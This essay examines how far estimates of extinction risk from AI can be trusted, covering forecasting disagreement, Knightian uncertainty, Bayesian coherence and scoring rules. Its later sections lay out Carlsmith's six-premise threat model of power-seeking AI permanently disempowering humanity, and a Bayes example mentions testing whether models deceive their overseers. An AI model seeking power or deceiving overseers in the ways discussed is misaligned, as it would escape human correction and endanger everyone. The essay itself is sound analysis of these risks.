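The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She contrasts a 30.5% estimate from nine expert forecasters with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Some of that gap comes from differences in the questions, since the higher figure is for the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the lower one is for extinction by 2100. Véliz also says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise say that if anyone deserves some trust, it is the superforecasters, because earlier research found trained forecasters more accurate than subject specialists. Although a wide spread is a good reason to distrust an answer picked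 at random, it doesn't justify treating every answer as equally bad.

### The reference class problem

To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer counts the accidents among similar drivers, perhaps everyone in the same city. With more information, the insurer can narrow the class to people of the same age who drive the same kind of car. There is no single correct class, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the answers from different classes might differ by only 20% or so, which is good enough for setting premiums.

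The choice of class matters more for unusual events. In 2015 people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped to organise the 2022 tournament, pointed out that "Grexit" still belonged to several larger classes, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. Negotiations often fail but states seldom withdraw from treaties, so the forecast would depend heavily on the class chosen. Tetlock still thinks this kind of reasoning is useful, even for surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

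Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far less like anything on record than Grexit was. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about forecasters' main uncertainties, which are whether people will build a superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

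The blogger Scott Alexander puts the risk at 33%, yet he agrees with them on this point. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he observes that the base rate looks like 0% or 100% depending on the comparison. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none has killed humanity. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times. Users of the forum LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

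Trusting a forecaster raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces, without any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody should start preparing, because skill at predicting elections probably doesn't carry over to aliens or, they think, to AI extinction. They also calculate that a good general record could hide a habit of greatly overestimating very rare events.

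They concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", which makes their conclusion harder to apply. If comparisons get gradually worse from coin tosses through car crashes to Grexit and AI, somebody has to say how bad a comparison can be before a government must stop using it, and they don't propose a limit. Nuclear war must be close to any such limit, because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but few people think governments should refuse to consider how likely another nuclear war is. Still, the concession doesn't provide a usable reference class for AI, because two comparisons that give 0% and 100% don't rule out any answer.

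### What a government must be able to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard than gamblers because anyone can decline a bet on the Kentucky Derby, but citizens cannot opt out of a law. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, in a form that anyone can download and modify. Companies and individuals who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a danger they may not believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A legislator who cites a 10% risk must therefore be able to explain that figure, and only the forecaster can provide the explanation.

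On this view, the burden of proof falls on people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions. They have to defend those estimates, including against the suspicion that the numbers are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons for that suspicion and deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might guess too low. They would examine a low estimate just as strictly if anyone used it to justify a restriction.

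But one group can impose risks on another as well as restrictions. Véliz, for all her doubts about p(doom), told The Irish Times that most of the risk falls on people who have no part in the decisions, and compared AI executives to the bankers of 2008. If building a very powerful AI endangers everybody, its builders are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people can demand a justification too. Governments already put the burden of proof on the maker in some industries. A drug company, for instance, has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the rule is justified because drugs have a long record of hurting people. That is a fair answer, but it brings back the question of how much evidence of danger is enough, which the burden of proof was supposed to settle.

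Their argument is stronger when they warn that a bare number can mislead the people who have to act on it. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, a figure many experts would consider alarming. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk calls Hubinger's estimate "a hunch with a percent sign", but she also reports it as a chance of extinction by 2030, when he had said within a decade.

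Some people who take the risk seriously share this worry. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) points out that in some circles "a 20% chance" means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". Ordinary listeners take it for an expert estimate, as Gold also complained. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess had been sincere.

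A number also leaves out much of what a legislator needs to know. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether mainframes or much smaller machines would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have been useless to the company. Similarly, a p(doom) of 10% doesn't show how the disaster would happen or which law might prevent it.

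The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, makes a more general political objection. He draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls such forecasts and risk assessments "technologies of hubris". In her view, they turn a decision about what people value into a technical matter on which only certain experts may speak. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a forecast of extinction from a validated model, but Recht worries about the authority of even those models that plenty of evidence supports, including climate models.

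### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty without numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability. With dice, people can calculate the chances in advance because the possible results are equally likely. An insurer cannot calculate the chance of a house fire this way, but it can count how many similar houses burned down. Knight called the third kind "estimates", which are judgements for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can do some sums, but his situation is too unusual for a table of similar cases to help him much.

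Knight proposed keeping the word "risk" for measurable uncertainty and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. The distinction still bears his name, often in a cruder form than he gave it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thought the difference was one of degree, and he doubted that anyone ever faces a decision with no basis of comparison. He also insisted that the manufacturer does form a probability, and that his confidence in it affects what he does. But Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to treat this probability as an objective measurement.

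Knight described a way to check such estimates. An employer can compare one man's judgements with how they turned out, instead of comparing one factory with others. Forecasting tournaments now do much the same. But Knight added that people normally judge a man's ability within a particular field of prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor's election forecaster knows nothing about aliens, so a record of forecasting elections is no reason to trust that person's estimate about them.

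John Maynard Keynes went further in *The Measurement of Probabilities*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he set out to limit the popular belief that every probability is measurable. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense and that even the weather was only moderately uncertain. But for the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper in twenty years' time, he wrote that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

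The philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) had already mocked this position in a review of the *Treatise*. He compared Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a non-numerical height because he can't see whether it is taller than the others. Ramsey's comparison is a good objection to anyone who thinks a quantity must be non-numerical because it is hard to measure. It is a weaker objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept giving a probability for a unique event in principle and say only that nobody has yet measured existential risk reliably.

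Keynes thought that people could not simply decline to judge, because the need to act forces them to behave as if they had made a proper calculation. One way they do this, he wrote, is to fall back on the average opinion of everybody else, who may be better informed. He warned that opinion with so flimsy a basis could change suddenly and violently. Surveys of AI researchers fit this description quite well. The researchers' median estimate had doubled to 10% by December 2024, although that may also have been a sensible response to faster progress.

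Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a state should justify what it imposes on people, but it can do so without a number, by giving reasons that citizens can examine. Keynes wrote in 1937 that nobody could calculate the probability of a European war, which began two and a half years later. Britain was already rearming, at great public expense. A minister could not have given voters a sound figure for the chance of war, but could have pointed to Germany's own rearmament and its troops in the Rhineland. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept that a case can be made without a number. They praise the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk, which contains no probability, for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it. Someone could therefore accept all their criticisms of p(doom) and still argue for restrictions on other grounds.

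### Carl Sagan's higher standard

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) accepted that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims about less serious matters. He then tried to meet that standard for a full nuclear war, which had never happened and whose effects, he noted, nobody could test by experiment.

Sagan and four colleagues instead calculated how much smoke and dust such a war would put into the air and how much sunlight this would block. They modelled several dozen versions of the war, varying the quantities they were unsure about. Most led to months of severe cold, and other scientists' calculations gave similar results. The team could also explain why hundreds of megatons of bomb tests had not cooled the climate. The tests had taken place over many years, in deserts and on coral atolls, where they started no large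 fires.

This is the kind of deduction that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing for AI. Scientists had no record of past nuclear winters, but they understood smoke and sunlight well enough to make calculations that others could repeat. A model alone would not have been enough. Recht recalls that Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and that a computer simulation called World3 then made similar fears look scientific with charts and numbers. Such false alarms are a good reason for Sagan's higher standard.

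Critics of p(doom) would find a later passage in the article less welcome. Sagan admitted that nobody could know whether the worst would happen, but with so much at stake he thought it "wise to contemplate the worst", particularly if the probability was "not extremely small". He never said what the probability was, yet he wanted governments to cut their arsenals, as fast as they could, below the level that could conceivably cause the catastrophe. He thought precautions against a nuclear winter required much less evidence than the great deal he wanted before anyone believed in one.

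### What follows if nobody can estimate the risk

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about all of this, someone who believed in a 10% risk only because Hubinger had said so no longer has a reason to believe it. But that person has no new reason to believe in a 0.01% risk either, because the argument doesn't establish how large the danger is.

Alexander coined the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the inference from "nobody can predict what will happen" to "it will be fine". He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody can foresee the results of such a radical technology, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that society should go ahead with the technology. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, but nobody would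 conclude that the ship was harmless.

The forecaster in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has no evidence that aliens exist, so people can safely ignore the forecast. Alexander's astronomers can see the alien starship and are unsure only about what it will do. AI resembles the starship in that companies are building ever more capable systems and say they intend to continue, but nobody has yet observed a system that could overpower humanity. How strange it seems to worry about AI without a base rate probably depends on which comparison a person finds closer.

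Ignorance is no more a reason for a high estimate than for a low one. Alexander says that someone with no information at all about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But the result depends on how that person divides up the possibilities. Extinction gets a half if the options are that AI kills everyone or doesn't, but a third if they are that it kills everyone, rules over them forever or does neither. Keynes had shown that giving each possibility an equal probability leads to contradictions, as Ramsey noted in his review.

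Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible. But they also write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they leave their reasons for a later essay. A reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and why policies should have to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The first objection seems correct as far as it goes. Someone can argue that a policy raises a probability without giving an exact figure, but not without a view of what causes the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor had just argued that nobody has a reliable theory of that.

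Other defenders of probabilities argue that people who refuse to state a probability still act as if they had one. Suppose that a restriction would cost £10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe, and that a government values avoiding the catastrophe at £100 trillion. If the risk is p, halving it is worth p × 0.5 × £100 trillion, which is more than the cost whenever p is above 0.02%. A government that compares costs with benefits and still rejects the restriction is acting as if p were lower than that. The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction on similar grounds. Mises Wire quotes him as writing, "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities". But this argument doesn't show that the probabilities implied by people's choices are any good. A reckless driver's choices, for example, may imply a chance of crashing that is too low.

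Governments need not decide by weighing harms against benefits, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when the stakes are as large as extinction, such calculations can justify almost anything. They want a rule for restrictions on AI like the one in criminal courts, which sets what the state must prove before it may punish someone. Under that rule, a court can acquit a defendant without finding that he is probably innocent. But courts demand so much proof because most people think it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. It is much less obvious that the state should risk the end of humanity to avoid an unnecessary regulation.

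An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, disclosed the job and replied to the 2024 essay in a personal capacity, defending numbers as a means of communication. The writer argued that phrases such as "very unlikely" mean different things to different people, that "negligible" is itself a vague forecast, and that numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds. In the writer's example, a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given this a 1% chance, raises the risk to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

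The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting estimate. But this mistake helps the writer's case, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had used only words.

The reply also describes a successful forecast. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators still said there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that a crowd can make useful forecasts about a war for which Keynes would have refused to calculate a probability. But states have invaded their neighbours many times, and the forecasters found out within three months whether they were right. Narayanan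 and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of that kind.

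## The view that a subjective probability can be well or badly founded

Many philosophers and statisticians think some subjective probabilities are better founded than others, although Narayanan and Kapoor imply otherwise when they call them feelings dressed up as numbers. These philosophers and statisticians consider a probability badly founded if it contradicts the person's other probabilities, ignores evidence or comes from someone whose forecasts usually fail. Beard and colleagues add that anyone who states a subjective probability has to give reasons for it, so that other people can challenge or update it.

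### Coherence and the Dutch book

The least demanding standard is coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to obey the rules of probability. Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 paper, both defended this standard, measuring a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. Ramsey remarked, and de Finetti proved, that someone whose beliefs break the rules will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens.

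Suppose that one person, Anna, gave both of the inconsistent median answers from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI and 10% for the same outcome through loss of control. She would treat £5 as the fair price for ticket A, which pays £100 if AI causes such a disaster in any way, and £10 as the fair price for ticket B, which pays £100 only if the disaster comes through loss of control. A bookmaker buys ticket A from her for £5 and sells her ticket B for £10, so she starts £5 down.

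| What happens | Anna pays out on ticket A | Anna collects on ticket B | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | £0 | £0 | −£5 |
| Disaster through loss of control | £100 | £100 | −£5 |
| Disaster in some other way | £100 | £0 | −£105 |

Anna loses in every case, even if the bookmaker knows nothing about AI. Conversely, John Kemeny and others proved in 1955 that nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the rules of probability.

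Bostrom noted that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. A pessimist can partly get round this by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But Anna would be inconsistent even if she never placed a bet, because she values ticket B more than ticket A, although A pays whenever B does.

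### Evidence and known chances

Coherence on its own permits almost any estimate of extinction, so much depends on how a person responds to evidence. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and researchers are about to test whether advanced models deceive their overseers. This person thinks a bad result is 60% likely if a catastrophe is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. The overall probability of a bad result is then 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 24%. A bad result should raise the estimate from 10% to 0.06/0.24, or 25%, and a good one should lower it to 0.04/0.76, or about 5%.

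The two possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 10%. This average always equals the starting estimate, whatever figures a person starts with, so nobody can coherently expect the next piece of evidence to raise their estimate on average. A forecaster who raises p(doom) after every alarming test but never lowers it after a reassuring one breaks this rule, and anyone with a record of the forecaster's past estimates can show it.

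In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a further rule, the Principal Principle, which connects beliefs with chances in the world:

P(A | the chance of A is x) = x

Someone who knows that a coin is fair should give heads a probability of one half, however lucky they feel. The rule doesn't apply if they have information about the outcome itself, such as a glimpse of the coin after it has landed. Someone who isn't sure what the chance is should average the possible values, weighted by how plausible each seems. For example, someone who thought Papale's 0.13% and Rougier and colleagues' 0.6% equally likely to be the true chance of a super-eruption in a century should give the eruption a probability of about 0.37%. With this rule, the geological work constrains beliefs about volcanoes fairly tightly. The rule constrains beliefs about AI much less, because nobody has measured the relevant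 chance.

### The Brier score and calibration

Defenders of subjective probability also need a way to measure how good someone's forecasts are. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed one in 1950. In its common form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

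Under this score, forecasters do best to say what they really think. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces f. The penalty will be (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, so the forecaster should expect a penalty of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it reaches its minimum of zero when f equals p. Someone who believes 10% and says 10% expects a penalty of 0.09. Saying 50% to attract attention raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and saying 1% to sound reassuring raises it to 0.098.

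Not every way of grading forecasts rewards honesty. If the penalty were the gap itself rather than its square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% but only 0.10 for saying 0%, and would do better to lie. Statisticians call a method that does reward honesty, such as Brier's, a proper scoring rule.

Honest people can still be overconfident. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a well-calibrated person's 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten. Good forecasting takes more than calibration, since someone in a town where it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster can tell the wet days from the dry ones.

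Training helps people judge probabilities. Beard and colleagues cite evidence that most people can learn to state their uncertainty reliably after a few hours' practice with free tools. They also cite a study by Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), who gave some volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament about an hour's training in probabilistic reasoning. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than an untrained group's. Yet few of the people who have published estimates of existential risk report any such training. Beard and colleagues complain that experts give a precise figure and surround it with vague language.

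No one can measure a person's calibration from a few forecasts about the distant future. A commenter on Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) makes this point about Ord's figures, and adds that we could only test Ord's calibration on other events and hope that the result carried over.

### The problem of priors

The most serious objection to this approach is that two people can follow every rule and still disagree enormously. Bayes' theorem is a rule for changing a probability, but it doesn't supply the probability a person starts with, called a prior.

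The effect is easiest to see with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. To update, a person multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a sceptic begins at 0.1% and a worrier at 30%, and both learn something five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The sceptic moves to 0.5% and the worrier to 68%. Although they agree about the strength of the evidence, they are no closer to agreeing about what to do.

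With plenty of evidence, the starting points would hardly matter. After ten independent observations of that strength, both people would be more than 99.9% sure. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962, provided that neither person starts by ruling out something the other takes seriously. But ten strong, independent pieces of evidence about human extinction are hard to find, and the most decisive evidence, extinction itself, would come too late to be useful. Beard and colleagues conclude that priors, which scientists can usually choose carelessly without much harm, are disproportionately important for existential risk.

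The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that two people with the same information should give the same prior probabilities, and that these should assume as little as possible beyond that information. His method meets both requirements by choosing, from the probabilities that fit the information, those with the highest entropy. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over all the possibilities and p is the probability of each. It is highest when the probabilities are equal, so if someone knows only that a die has six faces, the method gives each face one sixth. If that person also learns that the die's long-run average is 4.5, not the usual 3.5, the method gives 5.4% for a one, rising steadily to 34.7% for a six.

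This is an impressive answer for a die, because everybody agrees on the possibilities. People don't agree on them for extinction, and even the recommended neutral priors differ. Suppose a new technology has gone ten years without a disaster, and people want to know the chance of a disaster in the eleventh. If they start by treating every possible yearly rate as equally likely, as Laplace did, the answer is 1/12, or 8.3%. The prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended gives 4.5%.

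The doomsday argument, which tries to derive a probability of extinction from humanity's place in its own history, has produced a much wider spread of estimates. In Beard and colleagues' review, Richard Gott's version gives a less than 2.5% chance that humans will die out within 5,100 years, while Fergus Simpson's gives 20% for the next century. Gott assumed that humans are not living at a special time, so there is only a 2.5% chance that the present falls in the last fortieth of the species' history. If the species is 200,000 years old, being in that last fortieth would mean that fewer than about 5,100 years remain. The same reasoning puts the chance of extinction within a century at about 0.05%, 400 times lower than Simpson's figure. Both men wanted a starting point that didn't depend on anyone's opinions about technology.

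Another reply is to represent a person's belief as a range instead of a single number, as in theories developed by Peter Walley and others. Someone might be willing to pay up to £1 for a ticket that pays £100 in a disaster, and to sell one for £30 or more, but have no view about the prices in between. Such a person can still follow rules that prevent a Dutch book, and can learn by applying Bayes' theorem to both ends of the range. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of five, a range of 1% to 30% becomes 5% to 68%.

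Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number when the evidence is thin, but somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. A person who tries to avoid that choice by starting with every value between 0% and 100% will never learn anything, because however strong the evidence is, some prior in the range is extreme enough to cancel it.

People also disagree about how wide a range should be. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird thought this surprisingly precise for such a subject and suggested that even the order of magnitude might be in doubt. The commenter who discussed Ord's calibration suggests that Ord may only have been repeating his claim to have the right order of magnitude, because rounding to the nearest power of ten can by itself make an estimate wrong by a factor of up to √10, about 3.2.

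### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced the best-known example of a high estimate with stated reasons. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided one route to catastrophe into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities.

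He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He argued that they would often have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.

Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to do the same exercise, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their answers. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment added the views of 21 superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's answers with those of the superforecasters and two reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ben Garfinkel.

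| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 77% | 30% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 15% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 50% | 25% |
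| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.4% | 1% |

Carlsmith gave his grounds for each figure. He put the third premise at only 40%, for instance, although developers train systems by rewarding good behaviour and can't directly control or understand the objectives that result. He reasoned that decades were available for research, that tests would probably expose many problems, and that laws and lawsuits would deter companies from releasing a system they did not trust. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is still far from the end of human control.

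This lets a reader reject one figure and keep the rest, which a single estimate of 5% would not allow. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain can change its probability from 65% to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the premises, but even certainty about the first would not have brought the estimate above 10%, so he presumably raised others as well. The fifth may be one of them. In a reply printed in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he said he was considering revising it because AI systems able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to do more. By his own standard, the new estimate is less well founded than the old one because nobody can check it premise by premise.

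Carlsmith acknowledged that even his original numbers were very uncertain. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were fresh in his mind. He also worried that the scenario was a very specific story about the future, of a kind that usually turns out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who had chosen to work on the problem. He gave numbers anyway because he thought they make disagreement easier. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form sent to reviewers, also asked for rough probabilities rather than words such as "plausible".

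One reviewer, Nate Soares, put the overall risk above 77%, while another, the philosopher David Thorstad, put it at 0.00002%, nearly four million times lower. The answers show where the reviewers disagreed, even if a critic could fairly say that a method with such a spread of results has measured nothing. All but one of those who gave a figure for incentives put it at 50% or more, but figures for the difficulty of building safe systems ranged from Thorstad's 0.1% to Soares's 95%. Thorstad also wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power in the first place, a question researchers can study without waiting for a catastrophe.

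The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They mostly expected powerful systems that are hard to make safe, but doubted that the failures would grow very large and go uncorrected. Much of the remaining gap comes from the last premise, to which they gave 40% and he gave 95%. That premise is partly ethical, because it depends on whether a future run by AI systems could still be good. Skill at forecasting elections or wars may not help much with that question.

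### Whether many steps make the answer too low

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky argues that people who estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages usually get too low a figure. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which makes about 2% overall. Once Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

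Yudkowsky blames this mostly on a failure of imagination. Each later probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened, and people don't realise how much that would change their minds. Suppose a runner must win six races to take a title, and she is equally likely to be far better or far worse than her rivals. Her chance of winning any one race, considered alone, is 50%, and multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%. But if she wins the first race, she is far better and will win them all, so her real chance of the title is 50%.

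People can also forget that an outcome may happen without every listed stage. Many are reluctant to write down figures like 95%, so each extra stage lowers the total probability. Soares applied this last point to Carlsmith. He wrote that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain at every step will give each one a probability of around 50%, and will arrive at about 1 in 64 with six steps or 1 in 8 with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two.

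Rob Bensinger, who like Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related complaint in the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). The report's 5% chance of catastrophe implies a 95% chance that none happens, which Bensinger thought was far too confident. He asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to think a catastrophe likely.

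Carlsmith replied that leaving an argument in one piece is also risky, because it can hide how many separate things have to happen. The multiplication is an exact rule of probability, so any error must lie in the figures being multiplied. Gregory Lewis, who had taken part in forecasting competitions, supported him in the same discussion. He wrote that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For instance, a quarrel between two countries makes war feel likely until someone asks what would have to happen in between.

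Carlsmith also tried to guard against the problem by recasting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This is weak reassurance, since he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Soares's estimates are more informative. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he got 69% when he worked quickly through all six. Doubling the number of premises therefore lowered his answer by only eight points, while he and Carlsmith differed by more than seventy points on the three-premise version.

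The other reviewers' answers suggest that the bias is real but limited. Kokotajlo, who shared Yudkowsky's worry, gave an overall figure of 65%, although his probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%. The superforecasters' medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole argument was 1%. Some of that gap is a side effect of multiplying medians, and the direct answers might be the mistaken ones. Silver's failure doesn't prove the bias either, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Even if a six-step estimate came out several times too low, correcting it would raise Carlsmith's figure from 5% to perhaps 15% or 20%. Reaching Soares's 77% requires agreeing with him that safe systems are very hard to build and that society would waste any warning, and these claims about AI and governments have to be argued on the evidence.

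Carlsmith accepted that his product was a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power in ways that his premises leave out. He thought these would add a percentage point or two.

### The Stern Review's 0.1% a year

Carlsmith's 5% comes to about 0.1% a year if it is spread evenly over the years from 2021 to 2070. The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government on the economics of climate change, uses the same annual figure but gives almost no argument for it.

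Stern needed the figure for a different purpose, to set a discount rate. Economists who compare the costs of cutting emissions now with the benefits to people in the future usually give later benefits less weight, partly because they are later. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less merely because they will be born later. The only good reason he saw for such a discount was that future people might never exist. If the chance of extinction is a constant δ per year, the probability that anybody is alive after t years is exp(−δt), so he could use δ as the discount rate. He chose 0.1%, so a benefit in a hundred years counts for 90.5% as much as the same benefit today.

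It follows that humanity has a 9.5% chance of dying out within a century. Stern remarked that this seemed high, since a species that had always faced such odds would have been remarkably lucky to last so long. But the exact value hardly mattered to him, because anything close to zero would have led to much the same conclusion about climate change. The economist William Nordhaus thought a discount rate of 0.1% far too low and preferred 1.5%. Stern's critics were not worried that he had exaggerated the danger of extinction.

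Ten years later, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, cited the number without its context in its 2016 report on catastrophic risks, calling it Stern's estimate of the annual chance of extinction. The Atlantic then reported that the average American was more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction as in a car crash. The foundation asked for a correction, and the magazine added a note admitting that it had presented a modelling assumption as a scholarly estimate.

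Stern's figure still appears in surveys of existential risk. Beard and colleagues include it among published claims, but class it with individual opinions given without clear reasoning and mention that Stern wanted it for a discount rate. A reader who thinks Carlsmith's 5% is too high can ask which of his six premises he got wrong, but Stern offered no premises to dispute because he had never set out to measure the risk.

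## The view that very high estimates in particular deserve disbelief

Someone can accept that subjective probabilities may be well founded and still distrust the highest ones. Critics who take this view think that a 50% or 95% estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is mainly a reason to doubt the estimate. A doctor would likewise doubt a thermometer that showed a patient's temperature as 50°C. These critics argue that predictions of doom have a terrible record and that the people who make them are unusually worried and talk mostly to one another.

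### Failed predictions of doom

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Three years later he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026). Instead, the world's death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), and the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. Ehrlich also bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive during the 1980s. Their price, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

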